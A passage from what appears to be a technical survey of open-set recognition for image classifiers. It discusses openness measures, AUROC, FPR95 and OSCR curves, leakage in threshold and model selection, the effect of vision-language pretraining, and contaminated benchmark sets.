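The revised openness formula does not specify whether known unknown classes count as training classes. In the example, seven of the ten training classes are known unknown because the classifier is not meant to recognise them. Geng and colleagues define $C_{TR}$ as the classes used in training, which includes these seven. But they also write that openness should depend on what is known about known known classes in training and unknown unknown classes in testing. If only the three known known classes count, openness rises from 0.11 to 0.42. For unsorted negatives, such as background regions of photographs, there is no way to tell how many classes to count. It is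 safest to report the number of classes of each type and omit the formula.

Even when the class count is agreed, openness does not measure how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones. The table gives the revised openness of five standard tests, calculated from their class counts, beside the results of a strong ordinary classifier trained by Vaze and colleagues. The last column is the chance, in percent, that the classifier gives a random image from a known class a higher score than a random image from an unknown class.

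| Test | Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness | Known image scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 4 | 0.13 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 0.13 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 0.33 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 0.63 | 96.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 0.57 | 83.0 |

CIFAR+50 is far more open than CIFAR-10 but easier. A likely reason is that its known classes are vehicles such as ships and trucks, while many of its unknown classes are animals such as bees and porcupines.

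The known classes also differ between these tests. Vaze and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on ImageNet by keeping the same 1,000 known classes and choosing two sets of 1,000 unknown classes, one "easy" and one "hard". They ranked the candidates by the sum of each class's distances to all the known classes in the ImageNet hierarchy. Both sets have an openness of 0.18, but the result was 5 to 6 points lower on the hard set. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen unknown classes, which raises openness to 0.59, lowered the result by only about 0.6 points.

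Adding up the distances also has a weakness, because an unknown class that is almost identical to one known class but far from the other 999 can have a large total and be placed in the easy set. For collections of birds, cars and aircraft, Vaze and colleagues instead compared listed attributes, such as the shape of a bird's bill, and looked for similarity to any of the known classes. This suits the problem better because one similar class is enough to cause a mistake.

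### AUROC, false positives and the OSCR curve

Four digits and four Devanagari characters can illustrate the common measures. Suppose the network's highest class scores are 0.98, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60 for the four digits, and 0.95, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.30 for the four characters. The digit that scores 0.90 is a 7 that the network misclassifies as a 1. Each row of the table shows the results at one threshold.

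| Threshold | Digits accepted | Digits accepted and correctly named | Characters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 75% | 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the second column against the last as the threshold moves. The area under the curve, or AUROC, equals the probability that a random digit scores higher than a random character, so counting pairs also gives its value. The first digit outscores all four characters, the next two outscore three each, and the last outscores two. The digit therefore scores higher in 12 of 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

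The false positive rate at 95% true positives, often written FPR95, describes a single point on the curve. The developer lowers the threshold until the network accepts at least 95% of the digits, then calculates the share of the characters it also accepts. With only four digits, the network has to accept them all. At that threshold it also accepts two of the four characters, so the FPR95 is 50%.

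Some authors swap the roles and treat unknown images as the positives. *Open Horizons* does this, so its figure is the share of known images the system rejects when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. Catching all four characters in the example means rejecting three of the four digits, so the same scores give 75% instead of 50%. The lowest rate in *Open Horizons*, 37.6%, means that the system would reject more than a third of known images, not that it would accept that share of unknown ones.

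Neither AUROC nor FPR95 takes account of the 7 that the network reads as a 1. If the network misnamed all four digits, both would stay the same. Dhamija and colleagues proposed the open-set classification rate curve, or OSCR curve, to cover naming and rejection together. They adapted it from a curve used in face recognition. For each threshold $\theta$ it uses two rates:

$$\text{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{known samples given the right name with a score above } \theta}{\text{all known samples}}$$

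$$\text{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{unknown samples whose highest score is above } \theta}{\text{all unknown samples}}$$

CCR stands for correct classification rate. In the example, the curve passes through a CCR of 25% at a false positive rate of 0%, 50% at 25%, and 75% at 50%. At the right-hand end, the network accepts everything, so the CCR equals its closed-set accuracy. Each percentage given earlier for accepting 1% of unknown samples is a single point on such a curve.

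A curve may stop at its left-hand end before the false positive rate reaches zero. A computer stores scores with limited precision, so a very confident network can give some unknown images a score of exactly 1. If 2% of the unknown images get that score, no threshold below 1 can bring the false positive rate under 2%. Because of such cases, Palechor and colleagues changed "greater than or equal to" in the original definition to "greater than". They also ignore the score of a background class when applying the threshold, since a low background score doesn't mean that any particular digit is likely.

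Papers often report only the area under the OSCR curve, which, like AUROC, doesn't show how a method performs at a particular false positive rate. Koch and colleagues note that most applications need a false positive rate below 10%, which covers only a small part of the AUROC, so a method can raise its score by improving at rates too high for most applications. A method with a high AUROC can still accept many unknowns, as the dwarf statues show. With image features from a network called DINOv2, the program had an AUROC of 0.896, but when the threshold accepted 90% of known statues, it also accepted 38.3% of unknown ones. With the newer DINOv3, the AUROC was 0.926, and the program still accepted 21.6% of unknown statues.

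Other measures have more serious faults. One counts all unknown samples as a single extra class and reports overall accuracy at each threshold. Dhamija and colleagues object that the result depends on how many unknown samples the test includes. Squaring all the scores also changes the result, even though it preserves their order and therefore every decision the network could make. Palechor and colleagues criticise a version of the F-measure that sets a separate threshold for each class. With separate thresholds, one image can count as a beagle, a poodle and an unknown at once, and researchers often pick the thresholds that give the best result on the test set.

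Papers increasingly report several measures. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026), for instance, reports closed-set accuracy, AUROC and OSCR separately. This lets readers see whether a low OSCR comes from poor classification of known classes or poor rejection of unknown ones.

### Two kinds of unknown class, two figures

All these measures need a set of unknown test samples, and the result depends on which types of class the set contains. Suppose a digit reader has been trained to reject letters. At one threshold, it accepts as digits 20 of 1,000 new letter images and 150 of 1,000 Devanagari characters.

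| Test samples | Accepted as digits | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 letters | 20 | 2% |
| 1,000 Devanagari characters | 150 | 15% |
| Both together | 170 | 8.5% |
| 9,000 letters and 1,000 Devanagari characters | 330 | 3.3% |

The last row adds 8,000 letters, which the reader accepts at the same rate of 2%. The pooled rate falls from 8.5% to 3.3%, although the reader still accepts 15% of the Devanagari characters. A developer who set a 5% limit on the pooled rate would reject the reader on the first test and approve it on the second.

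Papers should report results for known unknown and unknown unknown classes separately. Pooling them can be reasonable for a system whose traffic is well understood. If nine in ten of the unknown forms at a sorting office show letters, then 3.3% is the right estimate for that office. But the developer can calculate that figure from the two separate rates, and an office with a different mix would need those rates, which can't be recovered from the pooled one.

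The definition of the OSCR curve is unclear about which unknown samples to count. Dhamija and colleagues describe the false positive rate in their text as a share of all unknown samples, but their formula uses only samples of unknown unknown classes. This doesn't affect their experiments, which report only on unknown unknown classes. In a test that also includes known unknown classes, two researchers following the same paper could obtain false positive rates of 8.5% and 15%.

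### The ImageNet protocols

Palechor and colleagues designed three tests that separate the types of class from the start. They consider the term "known unknown" more confusing than helpful, so they call these classes "negative" and classes absent from training "unknown". They take all the images from the 1,000-class ImageNet contest and assign each class a role based on its position in the WordNet hierarchy.

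| Protocol | Known classes | Negative classes | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 kinds of dog | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 classes that are not animals |
| P2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals |
| P3 | 151 mixed animals, plants and objects | 97 from the same mixture | 164 from the same mixture |

In P1 the unknown classes have little in common with dogs, while in P2 they share features such as fur. In P3 all three groups come from the same branches of the hierarchy, so a network cannot succeed just by detecting an unusual kind of object. The networks train on 80% of the original training images of the known and negative classes, and the other 20% are used to check progress. Neither part contains images of unknown classes. The test set has 50 new images per class for all three types.

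The protocols rank in roughly the opposite order by how hard it is to name the known classes. P1 requires telling 116 kinds of dog apart, which is hard, while the known classes of P3 are more varied. A comparison between P1 and P3 therefore cannot isolate the effect of similarity between known and unknown classes. Comparing methods within one protocol avoids this problem.

Palechor and colleagues trained the same type of network in three ways: with ordinary softmax on the known classes only, with a background class, and with the Entropic Open-Set loss. They drew one OSCR curve for the negative test images and another for the unknown ones. At the right-hand end of the curves, where the network rejects nothing, all three had similar accuracy in every protocol, so training with negatives did not make the networks noticeably worse at classifying images of known classes.

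On negative classes, both methods trained with negatives beat ordinary softmax, and the Entropic Open-Set loss was generally the better of the two. Most of this advantage disappeared on unknown classes. In P1, the Entropic Open-Set loss almost eliminated high scores for unknown images, but it helped only at higher false positive rates. In P2 and P3, training with negatives brought no clear improvement, and many unknown images received very high scores however the network was trained.

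A single curve for all images to be rejected would have hidden this difference by showing a moderate gain in every protocol, and a reader might have expected the same gain on new classes. The experiment covers only three fairly simple methods, and Palechor and colleagues say that better settings might improve them. Bisgin and colleagues later found consistent results in dog experiments that follow the layout of P1 and P2.

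### Leakage through thresholds and model selection

Choosing a rejection threshold on test samples can improve a classifier's results on those samples even if the network never trained on them. Suppose a developer trains a network on digits and letters, tries several thresholds on a Devanagari test set, and keeps the best one. The threshold is part of the classifier, so the Devanagari samples influenced its design even though they didn't affect the network's weights. The Devanagari classes are now known unknown classes for the developer, and the test no longer measures how well the system would handle a script that played no part in its design.

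Choosing between models has the same effect. Suppose 20 versions of a network all accept 15% of samples from new scripts on average, but their rates on any one script vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the developer tests all 20 on Devanagari and keeps the best, that version will accept about 9% of the characters on average. On the next script it will accept about 15% again. Testing on more Devanagari images would not remove the error, because the versions do differ on Devanagari, but those differences do not carry over to other scripts.

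The OSCR curve also uses the test samples to locate its thresholds. A result such as "96.6% of digits at a 1% false positive rate" means that some threshold achieves both figures on these characters, but a developer without the characters could not have found it. The curve is still a fair way to compare how well two networks separate the same samples, but it does not predict how a threshold chosen in advance will perform.

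Researchers can reduce leakage in several ways. One is to set the threshold using only known classes, for example so that the network accepts 95% of held-out digits, and then measure how many unknown samples it accepts. Another is to split the unknown classes as well as the images, using some classes to choose settings and others for the final test. For example, the known unknown classes could be split into letters A to M for training and N to Z for tuning, leaving Devanagari for the final test.

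A developer with no unknown samples can treat each known class in turn as unknown. For the digit reader, this means training it without the 7s, testing it on them, and then doing the same for each of the other digits. *Which Dwarf Is This?* sets its thresholds in this way. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), which uses recordings of brain activity, trains on three of four seizure types, holding out each type in turn. It reports results on the held-out type separately from results on a further group of "true unknowns". This is sensible because a held-out seizure type may resemble the other types more closely than the other unknowns a hospital will record.

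For progress checks during training, Palechor and colleagues propose a number that needs only known and negative images. It is the average of two parts. The first is the mean score that known images receive for their correct class. The second rewards low scores on negative images, and for a network with $K$ known classes and no background class each negative image contributes

$$1 - \max_c S_c(x) + \frac{1}{K}$$

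With ten digits, a letter that scores 0.1 for every digit contributes 1, the maximum, and a letter with a top score of 0.91 contributes 0.19. Choosing a network by this number avoids using the unknown classes in the choice. It also favours networks that reject the negatives well, but the protocols show that this may make little difference to how well they reject unknown classes.

Some methods openly use unknown classes for model selection. One by Kong and Ramanan chooses its model using real images from unknown classes, and Vaze and colleagues leave it out of their comparison with methods that do not. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023) also describes "transductive" methods, which train on the test samples themselves. Transductive methods can suit an archive that has already scanned all its documents and only needs to sort them, but their results should not be compared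 directly with those of a system that must handle each new document as it arrives.

Leakage can be hard for readers to detect. Chen and colleagues set their method's threshold on known data and use no unknown samples for validation. The method combines two kinds of evidence. A rule chooses the weights from the known data, then shifts them one fixed step towards the second kind. Chen and colleagues explain the shift as a correction, because weights chosen from known data alone tend to make rejection worse. Without the shift, their main error figure on a collection of aircraft photographs would rise from 0.071 to 0.110. However, someone must have looked at results on unknown classes to learn that a correction was needed. Chen and colleagues do check the rule on a fourth collection, of cars, which is the right remedy for this problem.

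### Closed-set accuracy and the rejection of unknown classes

Vaze and colleagues found that networks that are better at classifying known classes also tend to do better with unknown ones, although one might expect their specialised features to make them worse. Across three methods trained on the standard small-image tests, closed-set accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95.

Part of that correlation comes from differences between datasets, because handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to tell from digits of unknown classes, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. The ImageNet experiment avoids this problem by testing many networks on the same classes. The correlation in that experiment was 0.88 for the hard unknown classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both.

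Vaze and colleagues took the plain softmax classifier that other papers used as a weak baseline, trained it for longer, varied the training images more and made a few other standard improvements. On TinyImageNet, its AUROC rose from 57.7 to 82.7 with the same scoring rule as before. Scoring by the highest logit instead of the highest softmax score added only 0.3 points. Averaged over six tests, the training and scoring changes together gained 15.6 points, of which nearly 14 came from better training. The resulting classifier performed about as well as the best specialised method, even after that method had received the same improvements.

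This is a strong reason to distrust claims for new methods that compare a carefully trained network with a carelessly trained baseline, but it is weaker as an explanation. Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate networks have better calibrated scores, so a low score more reliably indicates a likely mistake. But calibration concerns inputs from the classes the network has learned, so a network could be perfectly calibrated on digits and still give every Devanagari character a score of 0.99.

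A classifier's accuracy on known classes also does not determine how well it detects a particular set of unknown classes. The bird classifier of Vaze and colleagues correctly identified 86.2% of birds from known species. The same network had an AUROC of 88.3 against the easy unknown species and 79.3 against the hard ones.

Work from 2025 and 2026 further qualifies the finding. *Enhancing Multi-view Open-set Learning via Ambiguity Uncertainty Calibration and View-wise Debiasing* (2025) compares classifiers that combine several descriptions of each item. Most did well when they could accept everything, which is the right-hand end of the OSCR curve and the only part that high accuracy fixes, but their correct classification rate dropped sharply as the permitted false positive rate fell. In the seizure study, the classifier named between 55% and 74% of known seizures correctly, and its best reported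 AUROC on true unknowns was only 0.64. The researchers say that moderate accuracy limits how well any score can separate knowns from unknowns. This fits the original claim more closely, but the study didn't vary accuracy to test the correlation.

Chen and colleagues make the most direct challenge. They used photographs of 50 known and 50 unknown aircraft variants, and replaced ResNet-50 features with features from the stronger DINOv2. With a softmax threshold, the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and named correctly rose from 10.1% to 49.5%. Among unknown aircraft that the classifier labelled with at least 0.9 confidence, the system wrongly accepted 48.4% with ResNet-50 features and 86.9% with DINOv2 features.

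The experiment shows that a system with better features can still accept most of the unknown inputs about which it is confident. A person reviewing only doubtful cases would never see those errors. The experiment does not show that the stronger network is worse at ranking known images above unknown ones, which is what Vaze and colleagues measured. The two networks are confident about different images, so each percentage in the second pair refers to a different group of aircraft. With a softmax threshold, the percentage also depends heavily on where the threshold is set. At any threshold below 0.9, it would be 100% by definition, however rare such confident mistakes were.

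Chen and colleagues' method checks whether an image lies close enough to the training samples of the class it would be assigned. On the aircraft, it reduced acceptance of confident unknowns to 7.1%, but at that setting it also rejected 69.8% of the known aircraft. On the birds, the figures were 19.8% and 41.1%. The method did best on all three collections when compared with others at equal rates of rejecting known images, so a stricter threshold alone does not explain the gain. A developer would still have to decide whether a system that rejects most known aircraft is useful.

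## When it is unclear whether a class is unknown

A developer can usually tell which type a class is by asking whether the training set had samples of it and whether the classifier has to name it. This requires knowing what the training set contained, where one class ends and another begins, and what each test image shows. With modern image classifiers and their tests, at least one of these is often unclear.

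### Classes that may have appeared in pretraining

Many classifiers start from a network that someone else has already trained on a very large collection, often gathered from the web. Researchers call this pretraining. A digit reader built on such a network may have no Devanagari characters in its own training set, but the web collection probably had thousands.

With vision-language models such as CLIP, the developer may not need a training set at all. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that turns text into a vector of the same length. Pretraining adjusts both so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. To classify an image $x$, the user supplies a list of class names, and the model compares the image's vector $h(x)$ with the vector $t_c$ of each name:

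$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{h(x)^\top t_c/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{h(x)^\top t_k/\tau}}$$

All the vectors have length 1, so $h(x)^\top t_c$ is the cosine of the angle between the image and name vectors. Here $\tau$ is a scaling factor, not a threshold. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) sets it to 0.01, which turns small differences in similarity into large differences in score.

Suppose a model's list of class names is "horse", "tiger" and "panda", and a photograph of a zebra has similarities of 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20 to these names. The scores are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the model answers "horse". If the user adds "zebra" to the list and its similarity is 0.30, its score is 0.997. The network is the same both times, and its pretraining almost certainly included zebras. "Unknown" can therefore mean absent from the list or absent from pretraining, and the zebra was unknown only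 in the first sense.

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, use the first meaning, as Miyai and colleagues do. They tested whether web-scale pretraining had solved the open-set problem and concluded that it had not. They ran six models on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images twice, first with a list of all 1,000 class names and then with each image's own class name removed from the list. In the second test, they counted every answer from the list as an error.

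With the full list, CLIP named 31,023 images correctly. A softmax threshold that kept 95% of these correct answers also accepted about 34,000 errors from the second test, or 69% of the images whose names were missing. As a result, only 46.2% of the accepted answers were correct. With the same kind of threshold, LanguageBind, the best of the six models, still accepted answers for about 62% of the images with missing names.

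The 46.2% figure depends on the test having as many unknown images as known ones, but the 69% figure does not. Removing one name from a list of 1,000 leaves the names of the most similar objects on it, so the test is harder than one with unrelated objects. Some answers counted as errors may be correct, because an ImageNet photograph can show a second object whose name is still on the list. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on accurate labels.

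Pretraining also affects ordinary classifiers. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) compared networks trained only on the 1,000 ImageNet classes with networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes. They tested both on NINCO, their own set of 5,879 images from 64 classes outside those 1,000, some of which are in ImageNet-21K. The table gives the percentage of unknown images accepted as known when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known images. The score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for how much features normally vary in each direction.

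| Network | Pretraining | Unknown classes without a label in ImageNet-21K | Unknown classes with a label in ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | None | 56.6 | 60.6 |
| Vision Transformer | ImageNet-21K | 31.7 | 26.8 |
| ConvNeXt | None | 59.3 | 66.8 |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet-21K | 31.0 | 52.6 |

If pretraining helped mainly because the network had already learned the test classes, the improvement should be larger in the last column. It is larger there for the Vision Transformer (34 points against 25) but smaller for ConvNeXt (14 against 28). Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference between the two groups overall, but they advise caution because one group has only 9 classes and the groups differ in difficulty. A class without a label may still have appeared in some of the pretraining images.

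With a sharper definition, anyone can tell whether a class is unknown in the first sense by reading the list of names. Telling whether it is unknown in the second sense still requires a search of the pretraining data. The type of the listed classes also depends on whether pretraining counts as training. If it does not, every name on CLIP's list is an unknown known class, with a description but no samples. If it does, most of them have had samples, though usually with captions instead of class labels. A paper can avoid the confusion by stating separately which classes were on the list and what its authors know about the pretraining data.

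### Names for classes to reject

Miller and colleagues tested whether a longer list of class names reduces the errors caused by unlisted classes. They added names from WordNet that were related to ImageNet classes, but not too closely. As the list grew, the models became worse both at naming known classes and at rejecting unknown ones. The researchers also added random strings, such as "braxl", and treated a match with one as a rejection. Without these strings, the model ImageBind assigned all 50,000 images whose class names were missing from the list to a listed class. With 2,500 strings, it assigned only 22,872, but its accuracy on known classes fell from 76.8% to 68.4% because some known images matched a random string best.

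Rozumnyi and colleagues used real names for the same purpose. Each name contributes an exponential term, as in CLIP's formula. With $K(x)$ for the sum of these terms over the known names and $R(x)$ for the sum over the names to reject, an image's score is the share that belongs to the known names:

$$s(x) = \frac{K(x)}{K(x) + R(x)}$$

In the zebra example, suppose the known names are "horse", "tiger" and "panda". If the name to reject is "zebra", the score is about 0.003 and the model rejects the photograph. If the only name to reject is "teapot", with a similarity of 0.10, the score is almost exactly 1.

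Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight vision-language models on 655 images from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. The table gives the average percentage of these images that the models accepted when they accepted 95% of known images.

| Names to reject | Number of names | Unknown images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven other scores) | 0 | 77.8 |
| WordNet names unlike the known classes | 5,000 | 74.6 |
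| Close relatives of each known class, listed by a language model | About 19,600 | 58.6 |
| The correct names of the test images | 522 | 13.8 |

Adding the 5,000 WordNet names to the language model's list made almost no difference (58.8%), so having the right names matters more than having many. This may explain why Miller and colleagues found no benefit from a longer list, since they deliberately left out the closest relatives. The last row shows that the models' features distinguish most of these images from known classes once the right names are available. However, developers could not use this method, because they would need to know the test classes in advance.

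If a developer describes a class without giving samples, and only so that the model can reject it, the class fits none of the four types. A known unknown class needs samples, and the classifier has to name an unknown known class. A sharper definition covers this case by allowing three answers to the first question (samples, a description only, or neither) and keeping the second question unchanged.

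### Unlabelled objects in training images

Training photographs often contain unlabelled objects. MS COCO, a standard object detection dataset, has labels for 80 classes, but the backgrounds of its photographs show many other things. A network trained on such photographs processes those objects without labels for them.

The effect of an unlabelled object in the training images depends on the training method. An object detector may learn to treat the object as background, which makes its class a known unknown in practice. An image classifier gets one label for the whole photograph. If many photographs labelled "horse" also show a saddle, the classifier can learn to treat the saddle as evidence for a horse instead of learning to reject it. It may then label a saddle in a shop window "horse".

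Unlabelled objects also make detectors hard to test. If a detector marks an unlabelled object as a "dog", an ordinary test counts a false detection, but it also counts one for a badly placed or duplicate box around a real dog. For each photograph, Miller and colleagues therefore removed all the labelled classes from the detector's list of class names and counted every remaining detection as an error. Seven detectors produced between about 113,000 and 1.5 million errors on 4,952 photographs, although most had a built-in "background" option.

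Many of those detections had low scores, so the totals alone exaggerate the problem. But when the threshold kept 95% of correct detections, at most 21.9% of the accepted detections were correct. The experiment measures what happens when a labelled class is missing from the list. It does not compare objects that appeared unlabelled in training with objects absent from training, so it does not show whether seeing unlabelled objects helps or harms.

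One workable rule is to count an object as a training sample only if it has a label that trains the network's response to it. Under this rule, background regions count as samples to reject, but the saddles do not count as samples, so "saddle" remains an unknown unknown class. The rule assigns every class a type, but it can assign the same type to saddles and to an object that appeared in no training image, so a developer still has to search the images before claiming that a class was absent from them.

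### Breeds, species and other fine distinctions

Classes can contain other classes, so whether an object's class is unknown can depend on which classes the classifier has to tell apart. A classifier that names dog breeds should reject a dog whose breed had no training samples, because that breed is an unknown unknown class. A classifier that only has to recognise dogs should label the same animal "dog", which is a known known class. "Dog" was also the right answer for the white dogs in Lakkaraju and colleagues' experiment.

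The set definition of Dhamija and colleagues can give conflicting answers, because the set of all classes may include both "dog" and "beagle". For a dog classifier, "dog" is known known, but "beagle" is unknown unknown if no training image had that label. A photograph of a beagle belongs to both classes, so it counts as both known and unknown. The conflict disappears if an input counts as unknown only when it belongs to none of the classes the classifier has to name. Bitterwolf and colleagues use a rule of this kind, under which an image does not count as unknown if it shows an object from a known class, even in the background.

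Applying the rule still requires a precise meaning for each class name. One ImageNet class has the names "orangutan", "orang", "orangutang" and "Pongo pygmaeus". The last is the scientific name of the Bornean species only, while the others also cover the Sumatran orangutan. Bitterwolf and colleagues count a test image as unknown only if it fits none of the names of any known class, so they do not treat Sumatran orangutans as unknown. WordNet lists "police dog" separately from the breeds, but most of its pictures show German shepherds, which are a known class.

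These decisions matter because many errors occur between closely related classes. The best detector in the NINCO tests accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, mostly as sea lions, and 91% of cat-faced spiders, mostly as barn spiders. It also accepted 84% of doughnuts, mistaking them for bagels, so the problem is not limited to distinctions that people find hard. A network trained on the ImageNet-21K classes, which include fur seals, correctly identified 92% of the same fur-seal photographs, which shows that a network can learn the visible difference when the training labels require it.

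Rozumnyi and colleagues found that 358 of their 655 unknown images (55%) showed a close relative of the class in their ImageNet label, such as another breed or a species in the same genus. A written definition can settle whether such an image is unknown, but it cannot help a detector separate near-known unknowns from known classes if the detector's features do not capture the difference.

### Known classes that look different

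A sketch of a horse still shows a horse, so the answers to the two questions are clear for a classifier trained on photographs of horses, and the class is known known. It is still unclear whether a detector should accept the sketch.

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that researchers agree on how to treat new classes but not on how to treat covariate shift, such as a known class shown in an unfamiliar style. Earlier tests either left out such images or counted them as inputs to reject. Yang, Zhou and Liu object that this conflicts with a main goal of machine learning, working beyond the training distribution. They propose a "full-spectrum" task in which a detector must reject new classes but tolerate changes of style. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), an updated collection of tests, follows the same principle and treats a blurry image of a dog as a dog.

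The scoring rule, SEM, combines two probabilities in a way that is meant to cancel out style. The first is based on high-level features, which reflect both content and style, and the second on low-level statistics, which reflect only style. In an idealised version where content and style are independent, the first probability is the product of a content term and a style term, so dividing it by the second leaves the content term. The numbers in this table are invented.

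| Input | Content | Style | Content × style | After dividing by style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 7 from a scanner that makes everything pale | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Devanagari character from the usual scanner | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

Before the division, the pale 7 looks almost as unfamiliar as the Devanagari character, but afterwards it scores the same as an ordinary 7. The method depends on separating style from content, which may not be possible with real features. It also discards useful evidence if the unknown classes have an unusual style.

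Yang and colleagues report that SEM significantly outperformed existing methods on three full-spectrum benchmarks. The result may not extend to other conditions, because a score also called SEM did worse than chance on open-set tests when Wang and colleagues combined it with outlier exposure.

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tests seven existing detectors for the same problem by comparing images of new classes with altered images of known classes. The altered images come from ImageNet-C, which adds distortions such as noise and blur, and ImageNet-R, which includes drawings and other renditions. All seven detectors gave many of the altered images, including some that the network had classified correctly, lower familiarity scores than images of new classes. A threshold that rejected a large share of the new classes therefore also rejected many correct answers. In the satellite-image experiment of Xiang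 and colleagues, an unfamiliar image type left the detector barely better than chance.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* says that developers build networks to give the same output when an object moves or its appearance changes slightly. Using that output to detect such changes conflicts with that goal.

Most of this ambiguity can be resolved by defining which kinds of picture count as members of the class. An image-search service may want a sketch of a horse to count as a horse, while a camera that counts wild animals should ignore a horse painted on a van. If each developer writes down the rule before testing, any case where the detector breaks the rule can be recorded as a clear error.

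### Test sets that contain the wrong classes

Even when a class's type is clear, individual test images can be mislabeled. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of eleven datasets that researchers had used as unknown inputs for ImageNet classifiers. They set aside unclear images and counted how many of the rest showed an object from one of the 1,000 known classes.

| Test set | Images with a known class |
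|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| "Easy" ImageNet set of Vaze and colleagues | 53.4% |
| "Hard" ImageNet set of Vaze and colleagues | 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360 classes used by Bendale and Boult | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| Textures, with four overlapping classes removed | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

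Some of these errors affect a whole class. "Hayfield" in Places overlaps with the known class "hay", and "organ pipe" in Bendale and Boult's set overlaps with "organ". Others affect single images, such as a photograph of a table knife that also shows an object from the known class "plate".

The contamination affects experiments described earlier. Bendale and Boult's test counted OpenMax as wrong when it correctly named a known object in an image from the 360 classes treated as unknown. Vaze and colleagues' easy set contains more known objects than their hard set, which probably lowered the easy score more. The gap they measured between the two sets may therefore understate how much harder it is to detect unknown classes that resemble known ones.

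Contamination also limits how well a detector can score. On Species, about 57% of the images labelled unknown are really known. A perfect detector with its threshold set to accept 95% of known images would accept about 95% of these, so its measured false positive rate would be around 54%, even though it had made no mistakes on unknown classes.

The test can penalise better networks more because they recognise more of the known objects. In one photograph of an empty desert road, a Vision Transformer confidently identified a roadside pole, which is a known class, and this was counted as an error. An older network, ResNet-50, did not recognise the pole and gave a low score, so it was counted as correctly rejecting the image.

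When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the known objects from the Species test set, the Vision Transformer's false positive rate fell by 25.6 points with a softmax threshold and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. Removing these objects widened the gap between the two methods on both test sets.

Contamination can also reverse the order of methods with similar scores. With an image network called XCiT, a softmax threshold accepted 79.8% of the original Species sample and a nearest-neighbour method accepted 82.5%. After cleaning, the figures were 69.2% and 65.7%, which put the nearest-neighbour method ahead, since lower is better. But only about 170 images remained, and the new lead amounts to roughly six of them, so the reversal doesn't establish which method is better.

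Test sets meant to contain only known classes can include images of unknown ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that earlier annotators had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators judged each image using a language model's description, a reverse image search and pictures of similar known classes, and a third helped resolve disagreements. They found that 655 images showed a class outside ImageNet and 962 showed a known class. They could not settle the other 980. Even among the 474 images that earlier annotators had marked "no ImageNet class", 197 showed a known class.

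The 655 images became the *Fi-ImageNet-1k* test. A strong classifier, EVA02-L, accepted 65.0% of them as known with the best of 21 detection methods, compared with 16.9% of the images in NINCO. The images are hard partly because people had already mistaken each of them for a known class when building ImageNet. The 65.0% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the classifier would accept unknown images in general, but it shows that tests on cleaned but easier sets can miss a large group of errors.

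*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents that mistakenly treated memos as the unknown class. The network had trained on memos, and the detector had used them as examples of familiar documents. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, much worse than chance, but rose to 0.911 after Balachandran retrained the network without memos.

The detector had correctly treated the memos as familiar. Balachandran proposes a check that flags a possible mistake of this kind when a simple classifier with access to the labels separates the supposed unknown class almost perfectly, but detectors without those labels do poorly. In controlled tests on small photographs, the check caught 18 of 20 deliberate mistakes and raised one false alarm in 32 correct set-ups. It also flagged one genuine but difficult pair among 24 standard dataset pairs, so a warning is a reason to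 inspect the data, not proof of an error.

Sharper definitions help little in these cases. Checking the training set would have shown that memos were a known known class. A person has to look at contaminated photographs. The 980 unsettled images show that even careful annotators with clear instructions cannot always decide, so a test should leave such images out or report them separately.

### Whether detectors answer the right question

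Even with clear classes and clean test sets, a detector may measure something other than whether an input is unknown. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that this is true of all the common methods, because none of them tests whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Detectors based on softmax scores or logits measure how uncertain the network is about which known class to choose, and detectors based on features measure how far the input lies from the training data in feature space.

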